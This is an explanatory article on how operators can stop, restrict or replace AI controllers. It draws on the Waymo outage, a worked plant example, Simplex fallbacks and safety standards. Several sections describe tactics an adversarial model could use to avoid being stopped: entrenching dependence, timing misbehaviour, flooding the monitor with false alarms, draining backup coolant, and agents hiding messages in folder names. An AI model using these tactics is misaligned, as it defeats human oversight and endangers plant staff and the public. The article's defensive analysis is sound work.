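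Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number, and some cars waited at junctions for replies. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., according to its later filing with the state regulator (Waymo, 2026).

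Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of the company's cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold up a car. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but that figure seems to count stops as cars.

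The consequences were serious in a few cases. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. At least three cars hindered emergency services: they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

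Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute, and a power cut raises the number of requests from 20 to 40 a minute. The queue then grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to join will wait ten minutes. The staff could have handled these requests if they had been spread over the day, but a power cut causes the cars to send them all at once.

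Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, pointed out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. That is hard for a remote-assistance system that handles each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a district as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they need fewer confirmations. It told city officials that it had increased training for hotline staff and introduced a system for prioritising problems.

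These changes should shorten the queue, but they also remove some human checks. Whether they are worth making depends on how many mistakes the checks prevented, and Waymo reported only the number of stops in its filing. The company also declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot judge whether another large outage would overwhelm them. The evidence suggests that a cautious default needs enough staff to handle peak demand. It gives less support to the broader claim by the director of Teamsters California, a union that represents truck drivers, who called the disruption a warning that such vehicles are premature in a statement carried by Fortune (2025).

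### How sure must an operator be?

Suppose stopping the model causes harm C whether or not the alarm is true, and prevents harm L if the model is misbehaving. If the probability of misbehaviour is p, a stop prevents p × L of harm on average. The operator should therefore stop the model when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose a misbehaving model at a hypothetical chemical plant would cause a loss of $50 million, and stopping the model normally costs $0.2 million in lost production. Stopping is then worth the cost if the probability of misbehavior is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. A good fallback would reduce the cost of a stop to $0.02 million and the threshold to 0.04%. If the plant has come to depend heavily on the model, a stop costs $5 million and the threshold rises to 10%.

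Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving in any week. A monitor detects 80% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal weeks. In 100,000 weeks, the model would misbehave in 100, and the monitor would catch 80 of these. It would also raise 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 weeks. Only 80 of the 2,078 alarms would be real, so the chance of misbehaviour after an alarm is 3.85%. Stopping the model after an alarm would avert an average loss of about $1.9 million.

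| Plant | Cost of a stop | Threshold | Average result of stopping after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fallback | $0.02 million | 0.04% | Gain of $1.9 million |
| Ordinary | $0.2 million | 0.4% | Gain of $1.7 million |
| Heavy dependence | $5 million | 10% | Loss of $3.1 million |

The same alarm justifies a stop at the first two plants but not at the third. The third plant's operators may be just as careful as the others, but a stop there would cause too much harm for them to act on the warning.

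The rule also applies when the monitor is silent or broken. After a week without an alarm, the chance that the model is misbehaving is 0.02%, so even the plant with the good fallback can keep using the model. If the monitor breaks, the chance returns to 0.1%. That is above this plant's threshold, so its operators should switch to the fallback until the monitor is repaired. The ordinary plant can keep using the model without the monitor, though the risk is not comfortably below its threshold.

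Better monitoring helps the dependent plant. If the monitor raised false alarms in only 0.5% of normal weeks, an alarm would indicate a 14% chance of misbehaviour, which is enough to justify the $5 million stop. At the original false-alarm rate, a second alarm from an equally good monitor that fails independently would raise the chance from 3.85% to about 62%, while a second copy of the same monitor would add very little.

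L, the loss that a stop would avert, is the hardest number to estimate. At the dependent plant, a stop after one alarm is worthwhile if L is more than about $130 million, and the loss from a fatal accident could easily exceed that. A plant's owner may also count only the part of the loss that the company would pay. If neighbours and insurers bear $40 million of the $50 million loss at the ordinary plant, its owner's threshold for stopping rises from 0.4% to 2%. The San Francisco taxis had the reverse problem, because other road users bore much of the cost of the stops.

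OpenAI's rule of pausing research unless staff can dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes suits work with a low C.

### How a model could shift the calculation

An adversarial model can protect itself by making itself hard to replace, without tampering with the stop mechanism. At the ordinary plant, an alarm no longer justifies a stop once stopping costs more than about $1.9 million. The model could raise that cost by choosing settings only it can manage, leaving its methods undocumented, or taking over small jobs that staff used to do.

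A useful and well-behaved model may also make the plant dependent on it, because people stop practising what the model does well. Growing dependence is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. The owner still needs to measure it, and can run the plant without the model for a day and record the losses.

The model can also wait to misbehave until stopping it would do the most harm. That harm changes from hour to hour, and on a power grid, losing a controller is most harmful during the evening peak. The owner should therefore calculate C for the worst hour as well as for an average one.

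#### False alarms

The model can also avoid being stopped by making the alarm less credible. If it often does odd but harmless things that trigger the monitor, false alarms might rise from 2% of normal weeks to 20%. The chance of misbehaviour given an alarm would then be only 0.399%, just below the ordinary plant's threshold, so an operator who follows the rule exactly would ignore the alarm.

People may stop responding even earlier. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US agency CISA and eight other agencies, warns that AI alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. (Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes.) It advises owners to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of real cases, which here means comparing the 1,998 false alarms with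 the 80 real ones.

But an owner who lowers the estimate after each false alarm assumes the alarms are random. If the model's own actions cause them, a tenfold rise in alarms is itself a reason for suspicion. The owner can set a limit in advance, such as three unexplained alarms in a quarter. Once that limit is reached, the plant runs on its fallback until engineers find the cause.

A cheap fallback makes this policy much easier to keep. If false alarms occur in 20% of weeks, a plant would have about ten a year. Stopping the model for each one would cost about $0.2 million a year at the plant with the good fallback, $2 million at the ordinary plant and $50 million at the dependent plant.

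### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s, combines a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. The capable controller runs the process most of the time. A separate monitor switches control to the simple controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable. The simple controller may waste energy or produce less, but it keeps the process safe.

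The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C, and its temperature can rise by at most 2°C a minute. The monitor checks it once a minute, and full cooling takes three minutes to work. The temperature could therefore rise by 8°C before the cooling works, so the monitor has to switch at 92°C. If it waited until 99°C, the simple controller could no longer guarantee that the reactor would stay below 100°C.

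ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes a similar arrangement. The backup uses non-AI techniques and can be another controller or simply a power-off. For processes that respond slowly, the monitor also has to make sure the system can still reach a safe state from its current state, as in the reactor example. The monitor may use AI, but engineers then have to show how independent it is of the main system.

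The same document describes a "safety cage", which leaves the AI in charge but keeps its commands within safe limits. The limits are hard to choose. If they are too tight, the AI behaves much like the limiter, and the plant gains little from using the AI. For example, if the reactor is most profitable at 95°C, switching at 92°C gives up some of the profit the model was meant to bring.

An adversarial model could push the reactor to 92°C repeatedly, so the Simplex monitor should not return control to it until people have investigated the first switch to the simple controller. The model could also weaken this fallback before a switch, for instance by using up the reserve coolant while the temperature stays normal. The monitor therefore has to watch everything the simple controller needs, including the coolant level, and switch while enough coolant is left.

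Simplex works best where engineers can define safety with a few measurements. No simple controller can take over from a model that reads scans or answers patients' questions, so a hospital that stops such a model has to rely on people or another model.

### Restricting the model before removing it

A model can keep working after losing some of its permissions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose surrounding an AI agent with control software that can allow an action, add controls, request a revised plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. The graduated measures in the American kill-switch bill follow a similar idea.

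The decision rule applies to each restriction separately. Suppose the dependent plant can confine the model to a narrow temperature range. This costs $0.5 million and would avert $30 million of the possible $50 million loss, so the threshold probability of misbehaviour is 0.5/30, or about 1.7%. An alarm that implies a 3.85% chance of misbehaviour therefore justifies the restriction, but not a full stop. The operators can then investigate while the possible loss is smaller.

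That calculation holds only if the model needs the wider range to cause most of the harm. If the model can do the same damage through the coolant pumps, the restriction prevents much less harm and may alert the model that the operators suspect it. Operators should therefore first restrict the permissions that could cause the most damage, preferably all at once. They should also decide beforehand when to move from restrictions to a full stop, or they may keep adding small limits to avoid stopping the model.

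### Is an older or related model a safe replacement?

Rolling back to an earlier version is quick, but that version may have the same fault that caused the alarm. If it does in half of all cases, switching after an alarm reduces the chance of misbehaviour from 3.85% to about 1.9%, still well above the ordinary plant's threshold of 0.4%. The older model can fill in for an hour while staff prepare a simple controller or manual operation, but it is a poor long-term replacement.

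A replacement model from another company may differ from the main model in more of the ways that ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends for redundant systems, such as having different teams, training data, hardware, sensors and AI techniques. But ISO/IEC TR 5469 also warns that inputs designed to fool one model often fool models with a different architecture, so an attacker who misleads the main model with a doctored camera image might mislead its replacement too.

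Models could also undermine each other's independence by communicating. Lu and Bengio describe how agents that were supposed to work separately in OpenAI's tests left notes for each other in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents started a new message board by writing messages in folder names. A fallback model that can read the files of the model it replaces might find instructions there, so it should start with clean storage and its own accounts.

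Lu and Bengio also mention peer preservation, in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. Researchers have not shown that this would happen between a plant's main model and its fallback, but the possibility is a reason not to let a related model decide whether the main one should be restored.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests using simulations to look for faults that two models share. This works for ordinary errors, such as misreading the same sensor, but less well if both models can recognise a simulation. A conventional controller with a few hundred lines of code avoids most of these problems, though it may run the plant less efficiently.

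### People as the fallback

Staff can take over from a stopped model only if they still know how to do its work. CISA's guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training teams to check AI output by other means, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

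Rehearsals also make stops cheaper. Suppose four rehearsals a year cost the dependent plant $0.2 million and reduce the cost of a stop from $5 million to $1 million. The threshold falls from 10% to 2%, so the operators can now act on an alarm. Each stop after an alarm then brings an average gain of about $0.9 million, which more than covers the yearly cost of the rehearsals if there is roughly one alarm a year.

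A rehearsal on a quiet day may overstate how well staff would cope if the model were stopped. Waymo's remote staff coped until a power cut brought many requests at once. A company that runs the same model at 50 plants may have to replace it at all 50 on the same afternoon. At least some rehearsals should therefore involve several sites and take place during a busy period. Some processes, such as the second-by-second balancing of a power grid, are too fast for people to control and need an automatic fallback.

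Human control can add risk too. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who cannot see black ice, does not understand why the autonomous car is going so slowly, and takes over. An operator might likewise override a model that has correctly detected a danger. Instruments that are independent of the model reduce this risk.

#### What CISA and its partners recommend

The guidance makes people responsible for functional safety. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop, and concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. If something goes wrong, AI-enabled processes should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety and incident plans, and make sure that suppliers let them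 disable AI features.

The guidance also recommends designs that send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network. An AI that only advises is easy to remove because the existing controls keep running. The plant responds more slowly, however, because a person has to act on the advice.

The guidance is voluntary and lets owners set their own limits. It suggests that they return to non-AI systems when, for example, the AI's output falls below performance and safety thresholds. This suggestion needs strengthening for an adversarial model, which should not stay in service just because its output is good. A broken monitor, missing logs or an unexplained change in permissions should also trigger the fallback.

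### What the next standard may add

ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not cover the control of malicious action in cyberattacks. It notes that the properties that protect an AI system against malicious inputs can conflict with those that make it functionally safe, and says this conflict should be handled at a higher level of the system's assessment. IEC TR 63069 takes much the same approach for conventional equipment.

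The document comes close to addressing the problem of a model with the wrong goal when it describes reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its designers wanted. It suggests that an independent system check the claimed results. Its statistical method for estimating error rates is less suited to a model that can recognise tests, because the method assumes that test data resemble data from real use.

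A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is preparing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. That would go further than the existing report, which only offers information. BSI describes Part 3 as a collection of worked examples that also considers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The comment period for the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.
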